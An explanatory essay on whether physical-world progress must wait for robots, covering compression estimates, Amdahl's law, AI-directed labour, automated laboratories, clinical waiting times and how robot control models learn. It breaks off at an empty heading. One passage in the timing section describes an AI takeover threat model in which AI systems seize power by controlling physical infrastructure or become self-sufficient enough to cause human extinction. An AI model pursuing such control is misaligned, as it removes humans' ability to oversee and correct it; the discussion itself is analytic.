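# Robots, self-replicating industry and the speed of progress in the physical world

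## Why physical fields are said to wait for robots

The industrial explosion is a hypothetical feedback loop in which automated factories and robots build more and better factories and robots, so that physical output grows at an accelerating rate. Interest in it comes from a contrast between software, which can be copied almost at once, and machines, which have to be built. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, assumed that the computers that train a future "powerful AI" could then run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Denain and Rivière (2026) stress in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that workers have to assemble each robot from physical parts in a factory, and they estimate that the world made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

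The better-known counterpart is the intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965, reasoning that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, because designing machines is an intellectual task. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, divide the loop by what the AI systems improve. They can write better AI software, design better chips or, with the help of robots, build more chip factories and so more chips. Training a new leading model takes about three months and building a new chip factory takes years, so Davidson and colleagues expect the software loop to start first and the chip production loop last. The two explosions overlap in chip production, because mining the raw materials,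 building the factory and running the line are all physical work.

Writers on the intelligence and industrial explosions often speak of compression, meaning that decades of progress take place within a few years. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the century after 1925 running ten times faster. People would have walked on the moon in mid-1929, and the first atomic bomb test would have come around 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. Forethought, a research organisation, expects AI to compress progress by that much, though unevenly. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology would speed up most, since researchers there can get far by reasoning and simulation. Drug development and high-energy physics would speed up less. Some of this unevenness is already visible. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes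 that AI systems have begun to produce original proofs on long-open mathematical problems and that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, while the robots he describes fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

### The argument step by step

Suppose AI systems can do all the thinking in a field that deals with physical things, such as drug development or battery design.

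AI would still need experiments to do research in physical fields. Amodei gives the example of particle physicists, who have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Biologists have to wait for cells and animals to develop. Scientists also have to run many experiments in sequence because each depends on the result of the last, so adding researchers doesn't remove the wait. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory whose owners want to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over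 several rounds.

Experiments need equipment and physical labor. Laboratories are part of what economists call capital, the lasting things used in production, such as buildings, machines, power plants and robots. Forethought accepts that laboratories and thinking complement each other, so each AI researcher added to the same equipment contributes less than the one before. Even a battery that works in the laboratory is of little use until a factory makes it in large numbers. According to Denain and Rivière, a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries.

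Binder argues that a slowly growing workforce limits how fast an economy adds factories. However cheap machines become, nobody can manufacture a new worker, and an economy gains little from factories it can't staff. He says this is why people today consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment.

So physical fields could advance at the pace of AI only once something other than people did the manual work. The candidate is the general-purpose robot, which need not be humanoid and can do most human manual tasks without being redesigned for each one. Factories would also have to build more robots and more factories without waiting for human workers. The furthest stage is full automation, in which machines do every mental and manual task that production needs.

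Each step is plausible, but the conclusion may claim too much. Slow growth in physical labor and factories would make drug development lag behind mathematics, but drug development could still advance. Forethought accepts that experiments, manual work and equipment all hold research back. Even so, it thinks a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not, partly because AI systems could plan far better experiments for existing laboratories. How far a field lags depends on how much of its work is physical, and can be estimated with a simple calculation.

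### The limit set by the part that stays slow

Computer engineers know the calculation as Amdahl's law, and Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science. If a fraction *f* of a job runs *S* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*S*)

Suppose a project takes ten months, of which six (60%) go on bench work or building and four on thinking, so that *f* is 0.4. AI that thinks ten times faster cuts the four months to 0.4. The project then takes 6.4 months, which makes it 1.56 times faster. Infinitely fast thinking would still leave the six months of physical work, so the project would be 1.67 times faster. Thinking ten times faster therefore gives nearly all of the possible gain.

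The same ceiling applies to a laboratory with a fixed staff. If its scientists spend 40% of their hours thinking and then hand all of that work to AI, they have 1.67 times as many hours for the bench. Further gains require more hands or faster bench work. If robots also doubled the pace of the bench work, the six months would become three and the project would run 3.3 times as fast as it did originally.

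| Share of the project that stays slow | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Infinitely fast thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 33% | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 60% | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The 60% is an invented figure. For a more realistic one, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, modelled a three-year biomedical project with 24 months of thinking and 12 months of laboratory work, which matches the 33% row. Thinking a hundred times faster cut the 36 months to about 12. To reach 3.6 months, they had to assume that laboratory work also went 25 times faster, and three of those 3.6 months were biological waiting time that they assumed was fixed. They then asked eight senior biomedical researchers to break down projects they had led.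 Cognitive tasks had taken 73% of the time on average, so speeding up only those tasks could make the projects at most 3.7 times faster.

The 73% probably overstates what AI could speed up. Hebenstreit and colleagues count everything except carrying out experiments as cognitive, including ethics approval and publication, and much of that time is waiting. They cite a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on a review in each round. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, lists more delays, including legal agreements between universities, permission to use protected genomic data, hiring and visas, and judges that AI currently improves almost none of them. All seven researchers who answered for experiment design called the hundredfold figure an overestimate, as did seven of eight for generating hypotheses, though eight people in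 one field are a small sample. On the other hand, the formula leaves out a possible speedup because it holds the project plan fixed. AI that chose better experiments might need fewer of them, which would shrink the slow share.

### Why the industrial loop starts later and runs more slowly

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, argue that the industrial explosion would begin after the intelligence explosion and proceed more slowly at first. They present the paper as a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

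Physical fields are expected to start later because AI systems have less data on physical tasks and a wider range of them to learn. People who work at computers leave a large record of how they work in documents, meeting notes and potentially screen recordings, while data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. AI research, which matters most for an intelligence explosion, also covers a narrower range of tasks than physical production and takes place entirely on computers, away from the frictions of the real world.

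To explain the slower pace, Davidson and Hadshar first compare rates of improvement. Computing power per dollar doubles roughly every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less. They guess that robot technology has a doubling time of one to four years, based on a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs had recently fallen by 40% in a year, after earlier forecasts of 15 to 20%. A 40% fall is equivalent to efficiency doubling in 1.4 years. This is thin support, because at that rate robots would be improving faster than chips. AI improves faster than robots only because it benefits from both chips and algorithms, and their combined gains double every eight months. A falling price is also weak evidence that robots can do more things.

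The delays inside each loop are a better argument. Developers who finish training a powerful model can run millions of copies straight away, while manufacturers who had perfected a humanoid robot would still need years to produce millions. Building a complex factory from scratch also takes longer than training an AI system from scratch.

Binder disputes part of this. He argues that an AI system able to do every remote job would have to master real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, and could therefore operate a robot. If he is right, the scarcity of physical data matters less, because the ability to control robots comes with general ability. Robots would still take time to build, and Binder expects the economy's total output to take several years to double for the first time.

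The physical loop may be slow, but it may also be more dependable than the software loop. Davidson and MacAskill argue in *When will AI transform the physical world?* that the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. Doubling the robots, factories and materials can at least double the number of robots built, because the second set can repeat what the first does. Doubling the researchers does not guarantee twice as many ideas, because, as Trammell points out, two teams that do the same work end up with one idea. Accordingly, Davidson and colleagues give the software loop about an even chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself and the chip-production loop about 80%, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. These estimates are judgements, and they assume that scarce raw materials are not an obstacle.

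Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages. The first is AI-directed human labour, in which AI systems monitor, advise and coordinate human workers. Davidson and Hadshar think this might raise physical output about tenfold. The second is fully autonomous robot factories, in which AI-directed robots and other machines replace human manual labour, including the labour of making more robots. The third is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a very wide range of structures, and work faster because small objects are quicker to build.

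### Doubling time and growth rate

Estimates of how fast this might go are usually given as doubling times. The doubling time is how long a growing stock or output takes to become twice as large. At a steady growth rate *g* per year, it is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by *g*, or about 0.69 / *g* years. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years (0.69 / 0.03 = 23), and one that grows by 7% doubles in about ten.

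A doubling time of one year corresponds to a *g* of 69%, although the stock grows by 100% over that year. The figures differ because the formula assumes that growth compounds continuously, so robots added in January help build those added in February. At low growth rates, the two figures are nearly equal.

Small differences in doubling time have large effects. A fleet of 1,000 robots that doubles every year passes a million in ten years and a billion in twenty. If it doubles every two years, it takes twenty years to pass a million. The growth rate is constant in both cases. Growth keeps speeding up only if each doubling takes less time than the one before, as it would if better designs kept making robots easier to build. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy would double its output in roughly a year without any new technology. The speed-up in his case is the one-time drop from today's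 doubling time of a few decades.

### Why the timing matters

Writers on the subject care about the timing because it affects which technologies arrive first. Davidson and Hadshar reason that if some fields need physical infrastructure for their experiments, progress in those fields may not accelerate until the industrial explosion has begun, long after software progress has accelerated. The industrial explosion would then reinforce the intelligence explosion by adding energy and computing power.

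A head start matters more when the economy grows faster. Binder observes that in an economy that doubles every year, a country two years ahead has four times the production of its rival. With a doubling time of five years, it would have only about a third more. Binder ties this to military power, since an automated economy could make shells and drones without defence workers and would need ever fewer soldiers to use them. Forethought suggests that authoritarian states might expand their industry faster, because they can sustain higher savings rates and are more willing to ignore environmental rules. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether such a state could lose the race to human-level AI and still achieve industrial dominance.

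A further worry is who, or what, controls the machines. Many of the ways AI systems might seize power involve controlling new physical infrastructure, so Davidson and Hadshar think a faster industrial explosion would, other things equal, make a takeover possible sooner. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that studies AI capabilities, calls a related milestone "self-sufficient AI", meaning systems that run their own mines, factories and power plants and could keep growing if every human died. She thinks any AI that set out to cause human extinction would need to be self-sufficient. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she says this milestone is more likely than not within ten years. Her opponent, the technology writer Timothy B. Lee, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

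Their disagreement is less about the speed of doubling than these numbers suggest. Lee allows 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. Starting from a thousand robots, even the lower total takes about 17 doublings, or one every 7 to 14 months, which is close to the pace that believers in an industrial explosion expect. But he doubts that the prototype is near, because today's humanoids lack the skill of a human hand and the durability of a human body.

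## What can speed up without robots, and what robots cannot speed up

If Lee is right about the state of robot hands, capable general-purpose robots may be decades away, so it matters how much physical work could speed up without them. That depends on why the work is slow. A furniture workshop may be slow because its managers plan badly, and better instructions could help. Electricity supply grows slowly because power stations take a lot of labour and material to build, and robots could help build them. A trial of a drug to prevent strokes is slow because researchers must wait years to see who has a stroke, and neither better instructions nor robots would speed it up much.

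Amodei suggests treating intelligence as economists treat labour or machinery, by asking how much a little more of it would add. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He lists five things that could limit the gains from intelligence: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, systems too chaotic to predict, human constraints such as laws, and the laws of physics. Some of these limits loosen over time, since AI might, for instance, invent a cell test that replaces an animal experiment. He therefore expects such limits to hold AI back heavily at first and less later.

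Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, build an economic model around a similar idea. They divide production into physical work and intelligence work, and combine the two with a formula that economists use for inputs that can partly replace each other. In a simplified form, with physical work *P* and intelligence work *I*, output is

(*a* × *P*^ρ + (1 − *a*) × *I*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

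Here *a* is the weight on physical work, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily intelligence and physical work can replace each other. If σ is below 1 and physical work stays fixed, output has a ceiling however much intelligence grows. Suppose *a* is 0.6 and both inputs start at 1. With σ at 0.5, unlimited intelligence raises output 1.67 times, matching the earlier fixed-share calculation for a project that is 60% physical. The ceiling is only 1.19 with σ at 0.25, and 7.7 with σ at 0.8. If σ is 1 or more, output has no ceiling.

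The conclusion therefore depends heavily on a number that is hard to know. Kording and Marinescu take their value from estimates of how far machines can replace labour in manufacturing, which is a different question. The ceiling also applies only while the amount of physical work stays fixed, so how fast a field progresses depends on what could increase that amount and how soon.

### Human workers directed by AI

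The first stage that Davidson and Hadshar describe, AI-directed human labour, needs no advance in robotics. Workers would wear a phone or similar device with a camera and microphone, and AI systems would use the recordings to advise them on the spot and find improvements across whole factories. The tenfold estimate is the product of three gains.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
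| More productive workers | about 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average; US labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour |
| Better-run firms | about 3 | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average firm |
| More manual workers | about 2 | People whose office work AI takes over move to manual work |
| All three | about 10 | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, rounded down |

The wage range is weak evidence, because a labourer who earns $26 an hour may have more skill than one who earns $13, but may also live in a more expensive city or do more dangerous work. Measurements of output are better evidence. One study of mostly manual jobs found that a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the average. Davidson and Hadshar extend this to three standard deviations, which gives 1.6 times the average, and a similar study gives 1.9. Only about one worker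 in 700 is that good. To reach a factor of two, AI would have to bring the ordinary worker to roughly that level. Some of the difference must come from strength, eyesight and years of practice, which advice can't supply quickly. But even the best workers may do less than a person could with perfect instructions.

The factor of three for firms is the largest and the most doubtful. Davidson and Hadshar take it from three papers, in which a firm two standard deviations above the mean was 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. They stop at two standard deviations because AI without robots would be slow to improve a firm's equipment. But equipment still accounts for part of the gap at that level, as do location, scale and the type of product. Productivity figures also often measure the value of sales, so a firm with a strong brand that charges high prices looks more efficient than it is. The first two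 factors may also overlap, because a firm can be among the best partly by hiring the best workers.

The third factor looks reasonable for rich countries. Kording and Marinescu cite an estimate that 60% of workers could work remotely at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic. If all of them moved to physical work, the physical workforce would grow by a factor of 2.5, from 40% of workers to 100%. It would grow much less in poor countries, where most people already do physical work.

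Extra workers also need equipment. If labour and equipment each account for half of production costs, a standard production formula (Cobb–Douglas) implies that doubling the number of workers with the same equipment raises output by about 41%. Output would rise more where machines stand idle at night, since the new workers could staff a second or third shift. Kording and Marinescu recommend investing in physical capital because it would make displaced workers more productive and support their wages.

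The low end of each range (1.5 for workers and 1.7 for firms), combined with 1.4 for added workers, gives a total of about 3.6 instead of ten. That would still be a very large gain, equal to 43 years of growth at 3% a year, compared with 77 years for a tenfold gain. Davidson and Hadshar think AI direction could spread quite quickly, but say regulation and people's willingness to adapt would affect the pace. They also acknowledge that higher productivity might reduce workers' freedom somewhat, which is a plausible reason for workers to resist constant monitoring.

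The gain happens once, however large it is. After AI has organised everyone well, output can grow further only with more people, more machines or better machines.

### Automated laboratories

In research laboratories, AI can direct specialised machines in addition to people. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, automated equipment runs them, and the software uses the results to choose the next batch. Most of the equipment is robot arms and liquid dispensers that repeat set movements between fixed positions. It is much less versatile than a general-purpose robot, but it already exists.

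In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 model to an automated laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins by mixing DNA with the extracted contents of cells instead of growing living cells. The mixture has many interacting ingredients, and GPT-5 had to find the recipe that made a fluorescent test protein at the lowest cost per gram.

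GPT-5 designed experiments for plastic plates with 384 small wells. Each plate tested 78 mixtures four times, alongside controls. A program rejected designs the equipment could not carry out. Machines then dispensed the liquids, kept the plates warm for about 20 hours and measured the fluorescence. GPT-5 analysed the data and designed the next round. Six rounds took six months and covered 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published recipe's $698, and yielded 27% more protein per litre.

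It is unclear how much of the saving came from GPT-5. Another team published the $698 figure, and the two recipes were not run side by side. A large improvement came in the fourth round, but by then the staff had also improved the cell extract and the DNA, and had given GPT-5 internet access and the paper with the record recipe. Smith and colleagues report no comparison with human scientists or ordinary optimisation software using the same laboratory.

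The throughput is a firmer result, though people still did much of the work. Ginkgo's staff prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines, and wrote all the protocols that ran the instruments. They checked by hand whether ingredients were coming out of solution, and bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. They also ran the final tests by hand in small tubes, and the $422 figure comes from those tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that laboratory work still needs experienced operators to handle practical details, and that the result covers one protein in one system. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the new recipes on twelve other proteins, they detected nine, only six of them in amounts large enough to see by a standard method.

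Automated laboratories in other fields also depend on people. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes and tests powders for uses such as batteries. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that the lab completes rounds of experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. When a rack jams or a sample spills at night, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the fault remotely. People also have to judge the results. The A-Lab's best-known paper, from 2023, reported making dozens of new materials within days. *Nature* later corrected it after outside scientists questioned whether the materials were new.

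Remote repair may become a normal part of such laboratories. Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, staged three faults: an interrupted transfer, a missing holder and a dropped glass vial. Volunteers fixed them by steering a robot arm with a 3D mouse while watching video from a camera on its wrist. They tended to finish faster when separate keys controlled the tilt of the gripper, although the study had few participants. One operator could in principle look after several laboratories this way, so the same number of skilled people could support more laboratories.

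The greater weakness is that an automated laboratory can usually run only the experiments its engineers built it for. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) presents AI agents that plan a laboratory's layout, build a computer simulation of it and develop the robot skills that a new experiment needs. The team tested the system by synthesizing quantum dots, tiny crystals that emit light, in an experiment with 96 wells and 19 robotic stages. Researchers set the goals and approved the plans. One synthesis is too little to show whether the method works widely, but if it does, it would remove much of the engineering that now makes automation expensive for small or unusual projects.

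The speed of these laboratories is hard to compare with a person's. *Infrastructure First* (2026) contrasts an automated system that can make 6,048 thin films a day with a chemist who rarely manages more than about ten organic reactions, but films and reactions are different kinds of work. Hebenstreit and colleagues give a clearer example, in which an automated system ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days, about 40 times as fast as a person who needs half a day for each. It handled 16 samples at once, so if it ran day and night, each batch took about four and a half hours, or roughly half a working day. The system was therefore no faster at any one experiment, and the whole gain came from running many at once without stopping.

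Producing data faster may therefore do little to shorten a project. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one cloud laboratory, which customers operate over the internet, that claims to produce data 90 times faster than before. The same company says its customers' average time to publication fell from about two years to one.

### Fields that need more building

Automated laboratories also have to be built and equipped. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a shared one at Carnegie Mellon University with 60,000 square feet of space and more than 80 major instruments. An existing laboratory can adopt AI as fast as its owners can connect the software, but building a hundred more like it would require construction crews, instrument makers and money.

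The same limit is much tighter in energy supply, which depends on the total stock of power stations. Suppose power stations last 25 years, so builders replace 4% of them each year. If AI designs a station that produces twice as much for the same cost and labour, total supply rises by only 4% in the first year and takes 25 years to double unless builders work faster. The same arithmetic applies to housing, roads and factories.

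Similarly, AI can help design better chips on a computer and may help existing plants waste less, but large increases in chip supply need new plants. Kording and Marinescu illustrate the general point with car factories, where smarter control can raise output and reduce scrap, but machine speed, safety rules and the need to keep every station on the line in step limit the gain.

Industries can also grow quickly with human workers. Davidson and Hadshar point out that the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high, with people doing much of the work. Those industries could draw workers, machines and materials from the rest of the economy. An entire economy can't, so robots would matter most if many industries had to expand at the same time.

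This distinction matters for large test facilities, such as particle accelerators or experimental fusion reactors. AI would certainly speed up work there less than in chemistry, since nobody can run 16 accelerators at once. But building one accelerator, or even ten, takes only a tiny share of a country's builders. A government that wanted one could move people to it, and AI-directed crews might finish it sooner. Unless a facility needs parts that only robots could make in sufficient numbers, how fast it gets built depends more on budgets, political decisions and the order in which engineers must build and test its parts than on robots.

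### Waiting times that neither thinking nor labour removes

Some physical work is slow because people have to wait for something to happen. Amodei and Hebenstreit et al. give rough lengths for several of these waits, and another comes from the cell-free experiment.

| Wait | Typical length | What might shorten or avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Cell-free protein reaction | about 20 hours | Running many reactions at once |
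| Growing bacteria or other cells | days to weeks | Cell-free tests, simulation |
| Animal experiment | months or more | Tests on human cells |
| Ethics approval | 50 to 138 days on average | Changes in procedure |
| Study in people | years, or decades for long-term outcomes | Stronger treatments, early signs of the outcome |

Six 20-hour reactions, run one after another, would have taken only five days of the six months that Smith and colleagues spent, so short waits like these matter little. Longer waits can dominate a project. By the fixed-share calculation, a three-year project can go at most 12 times faster if three months of it are unavoidable waiting, and at most 1.5 times faster if two years are.

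Amodei argues that many clinical trials are slow because the drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months, so researchers need a large study to separate its effect from chance. By a common rule of thumb, each group in a trial needs about 16/*d*² patients, where *d* is the effect of the drug divided by the ordinary variation between patients. A drug with a *d* of 0.1 needs about 1,600 patients in each group, and one with a *d* of 0.5 needs 64. If AI found much stronger drugs, doctors could recruit enough patients far sooner, and regulators would have an easier decision.

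The COVID-19 vaccines are Amodei's best example. Regulators approved them in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. However, the vaccines worked very well and the virus was spreading so fast that the trials soon had enough infections to compare, and few diseases meet both conditions.

A stronger drug does not necessarily shorten the follow-up, which is the time researchers spend watching patients after treatment. Directly testing whether a drug prevents strokes over five years takes five years. Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed eight researchers, including one whose project had to measure an effect three months after treatment. Robots could take the blood samples, but the researchers would still have to wait three months.

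Ageing is the hardest case because it unfolds over decades. Amodei thinks the most important missing tool may be a reliable biomarker, a measurement in the body that shows early whether a treatment is slowing ageing. He adds that it must remain reliable once researchers start designing drugs to improve it, since a drug could change the measurement without extending anyone's life. The surest check on a biomarker is to see whether it predicts how long people live, which would take decades if researchers started now. They could shorten this by using stored blood samples from people whose later health is known, but those samples can't show how people respond to drugs developed later.

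Even so, Amodei expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. Much of his case is that many discoveries can happen at once, even if each one still takes time. He thinks more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. Many of these discoveries do not depend on each other, and some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s, but took about 25 more years to realise it could edit genes in other organisms. Many AI researchers could look for such ideas at the same time. He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year, because experiments and new equipment need some rounds of trial and error however clever the designer is.

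Running projects side by side is a good reply to the claim that biological waiting makes fast progress impossible, but it has limits. Suppose a drug takes eight years to test and ten new drugs enter trials every year. If AI raised the number to a hundred, ten times as many drugs could finish each year, but the first of the extra drugs would still arrive eight years later. The trials would also need ten times as many patients, clinics and nurses. AI-directed staff and robots could help with the clinics and the nursing, but trials for a rare disease would still be limited by how many people have it.

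The estimate also assumes that biologists are short of good ideas rather than test results. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a company that used AI to take a lung-scarring project from its start to a drug candidate ready for preclinical testing in 18 months, instead of the usual five to six years. That is more than three times as fast, but it covers only the stage before human trials.

Legal approval and institutional habits also take time, but governments and universities can change them. Four of the seven researchers who answered the question thought AI could plausibly make ethics approval about 100 times faster. But all eight researchers said the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools limits progress, and six called this limit major or crucial. More robots would not change that. If a law required a human to sign every approval, applicants would still have to wait for the signature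 even if AI did all the paperwork.

### Which fields would speed up first

Biotechnology would probably speed up first, at least in the laboratory. Many of its experiments use small amounts of liquid, run in parallel and suit machines that already exist. The first useful products would be those that need no trials in people, such as cheaper laboratory proteins or enzymes for industry. Medicines would take longer, and many drug candidates could build up while patients waited for trials. Treatments with strong, quick effects would reach patients well before treatments for ageing.

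Energy would probably speed up later than medicine but could then overtake it. Research on battery powders and catalysts can speed up early, and *The convergent laboratory* describes a system that tested 30 catalysts in two hours. Energy supply would lag because it depends on building at a very large scale. Once robots could build power stations and solar farms, however, energy would have no equivalent of medicine's five-year patient follow-up. New kinds of power station that need a series of test reactors, each building on the last, would take longer than adding solar panels.

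Precise manufacturing at very small scale is the hardest to place. Davidson and Hadshar put nanotechnology last, but small-scale experiments use little material, so a shortage of factories may not hold them back. Progress might depend more on instruments for moving and imaging very small things, which a few skilled teams could build. Davidson and Hadshar allow that AI might develop advanced nanotechnology before an industrial explosion begins, which would reverse their order. How likely this is depends on how many rounds of building and testing the instruments would need, which nobody knows yet.

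Much of chemistry, materials science and molecular biology therefore need not wait for general-purpose robots. In medicine, even with a billion robots, it would still take five years to learn a treatment's effects after five years. The claim that progress must wait for robots is strongest for the mass production of energy, buildings and chips. Davidson and Hadshar think world energy use could grow a thousandfold or more before reaching physical limits. On the most optimistic estimate, human workers directed by AI might achieve the first tenfold increase, but the rest would need machines that can do the building.

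## How robots learn to handle objects

For over half a century, factories have had machines strong and precise enough for much of this building work. Industrial robot arms are more accurate than any human arm, but they repeat movements that an engineer worked out in advance. In the 1954 patent for Unimate, an early industrial robot, a person guides the arm through a motion and the arm then replays it. An arm without cameras will miss a part that lies two centimetres from its programmed position, so manufacturers build fixtures that hold every part in the same place. The robotics company Generalist attributes the reliability of industrial robots since the early 1960s to their precision and tightly controlled surroundings. Experts needed months to program a robot for a new job, which made sense on a line that made the same car door for years but not in a workshop whose work changed every week.

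General control replaces the stored path with software that uses sensor data about the scene to compute the movement as it goes. The same arm can pick up a shirt however it has fallen, and can switch jobs when someone gives it an instruction or shows it an example. Binder argues that control was always the missing part. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery, so the machines could already do skilled work when a person steered them.

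### From a camera image to a movement

Most current systems are vision-language-action models, neural networks that take in images and text and output movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in detail. The company Physical Intelligence released the model in April 2026. It has about five billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

Suppose someone asks a two-armed robot to clean a kitchen. A language model breaks the request into short instructions, such as "open the fridge door". A control model then receives the current instruction, the position of every joint, and images from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist. It also receives up to six earlier frames from each camera, taken a second apart, so that the robot can keep track of what it has already done.

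The instruction "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how a robot should grip the handle. An image generator can supply this detail by drawing what the robot's cameras should see a few seconds later, with the gripper in place. It draws a new picture at least every four seconds.

A smaller network inside the model then produces the movement as a block of 50 consecutive commands for the joints. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so a block covers one second. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands before it switches to a new block based on fresh images, so the movement can change within about half a second if the fridge door swings back.

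The network has to produce one movement when several would work. A person can reach around a cup on the left or the right, but a network that predicted the average of the two would drive the hand into the cup. π0.7 avoids this by starting from random numbers and refining them in five passes into one complete movement, so different starting numbers can lead to different routes.

Predicting a block takes between 38 and 127 milliseconds on one data-centre chip. Drawing a goal picture takes 1.25 seconds on four chips, so it runs in the background while the robot keeps moving. These times help explain why control models are small, since a robot with a glass slipping in its gripper can't pause for ten seconds as a chatbot can.

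In training, the model learns to predict recorded movements. Its parameters θ change so as to maximise the average over the data of

log π_θ(*a* | *o*, *C*)

where *a* is the recorded block of movements, *o* is what the cameras and joints had just registered, and *C* is the instruction and any other context. The score rises as the model gives more probability to what the recorded robot actually did. The model is therefore an imitator, and its skill depends heavily on what it has to imitate.

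### Where the training data come from

The most direct source of training data is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot remotely while a computer records the images and commands. The recorded commands have exactly the form that the model must produce, but each hour of data takes an hour of a person's time and a robot's. For *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), researchers at the Chinese company Xiaomi collected 338 hours of taking Lego apart and 400 hours of folding towels. Months later, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) described training on more than 100,000 hours of recorded real-world movement, which would take one person about 50 years of full-time work. Teleoperated movements also tend to be slow and awkward, because the operator usually can't feel what the robot is touching.

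Video of people using their hands is a much larger source of training data, but the roboticist Ken Goldberg doubts that ordinary video is enough. He explains in Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* that a flat picture does not show the detailed motions of the hands, and that reconstructing them in three dimensions is hard.

The results so far are mixed. *PhysBrain* (2025) reports that a model pretrained on first-person human video succeeded in 67.4% of tasks on SimplerEnv, a simulated test, while a rival trained on far more robot data succeeded in 57.1%. But the two models differ in many ways. In a cleaner comparison on another simulated test, adding the human video to an otherwise similar system raised the success rate only from 47.8% to 49.75%.

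Generalist gets around Goldberg's objection by recording the movements themselves. It has gathered over half a million hours of data from people wearing cheap devices on their hands while they work. It uses no robot data until the last stage of training, when its GEN-1 model gets about one hour of robot data for each task. With pretraining on the recordings, the previous model, GEN-0, succeeded 64% of the time on average across three tasks, compared with 19% for a version without this pretraining.

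Robots can practice thousands of times faster in simulation than in the real world, but simulators get friction, soft materials and lighting slightly wrong, so a skill that works in simulation may fail on a real robot. Developers can also use AI to generate artificial robot recordings. NVIDIA did this for its GR00T N1.5 model, which succeeded in 38.3% of attempts at 12 kinds of task that its teleoperators had never recorded, compared with 13.1% for the previous version.

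### Learning from trial and error

Robots can also learn from their own attempts. A robot trained by imitation normally picks up the mistakes in its data along with the skills, so developers used to throw bad recordings away. Ai and colleagues kept them and labelled every recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, the operator's software specifies a fast movement with a quality of 5 and no mistakes.

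To test the labels, the researchers trained eight models to fold laundry. They used the best 30%, 50% or 80% of the recordings, or all of them, and trained one model with labels and one without on each set. The models with labels kept improving as worse recordings were added, while those without could get worse. The labels make data cheaper because they make failed attempts useful.

Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, goes further by working out which actions helped. Physical Intelligence set out one method in π*0.6 (2025). A robot attempts a task many times, and a person takes over when it goes wrong. The software then estimates how much better or worse each action was than the robot's usual choice at that point. The model trains on all the actions with these estimates attached, so that it can favour the better ones.

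On some of the hardest tasks, including assembling boxes and making espresso, this more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved failures. But the best results came from models specialised for each task. Ai and colleagues then added recordings of these specialised models performing their tasks to the training data for π0.7, a single general model. It matched the specialised models on the tasks tested and was faster at folding varied laundry and building boxes. Physical Intelligence has since reported a method that speeds up precise tasks after only a few hours of the robot's own practice.

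### What robots achieved in 2026

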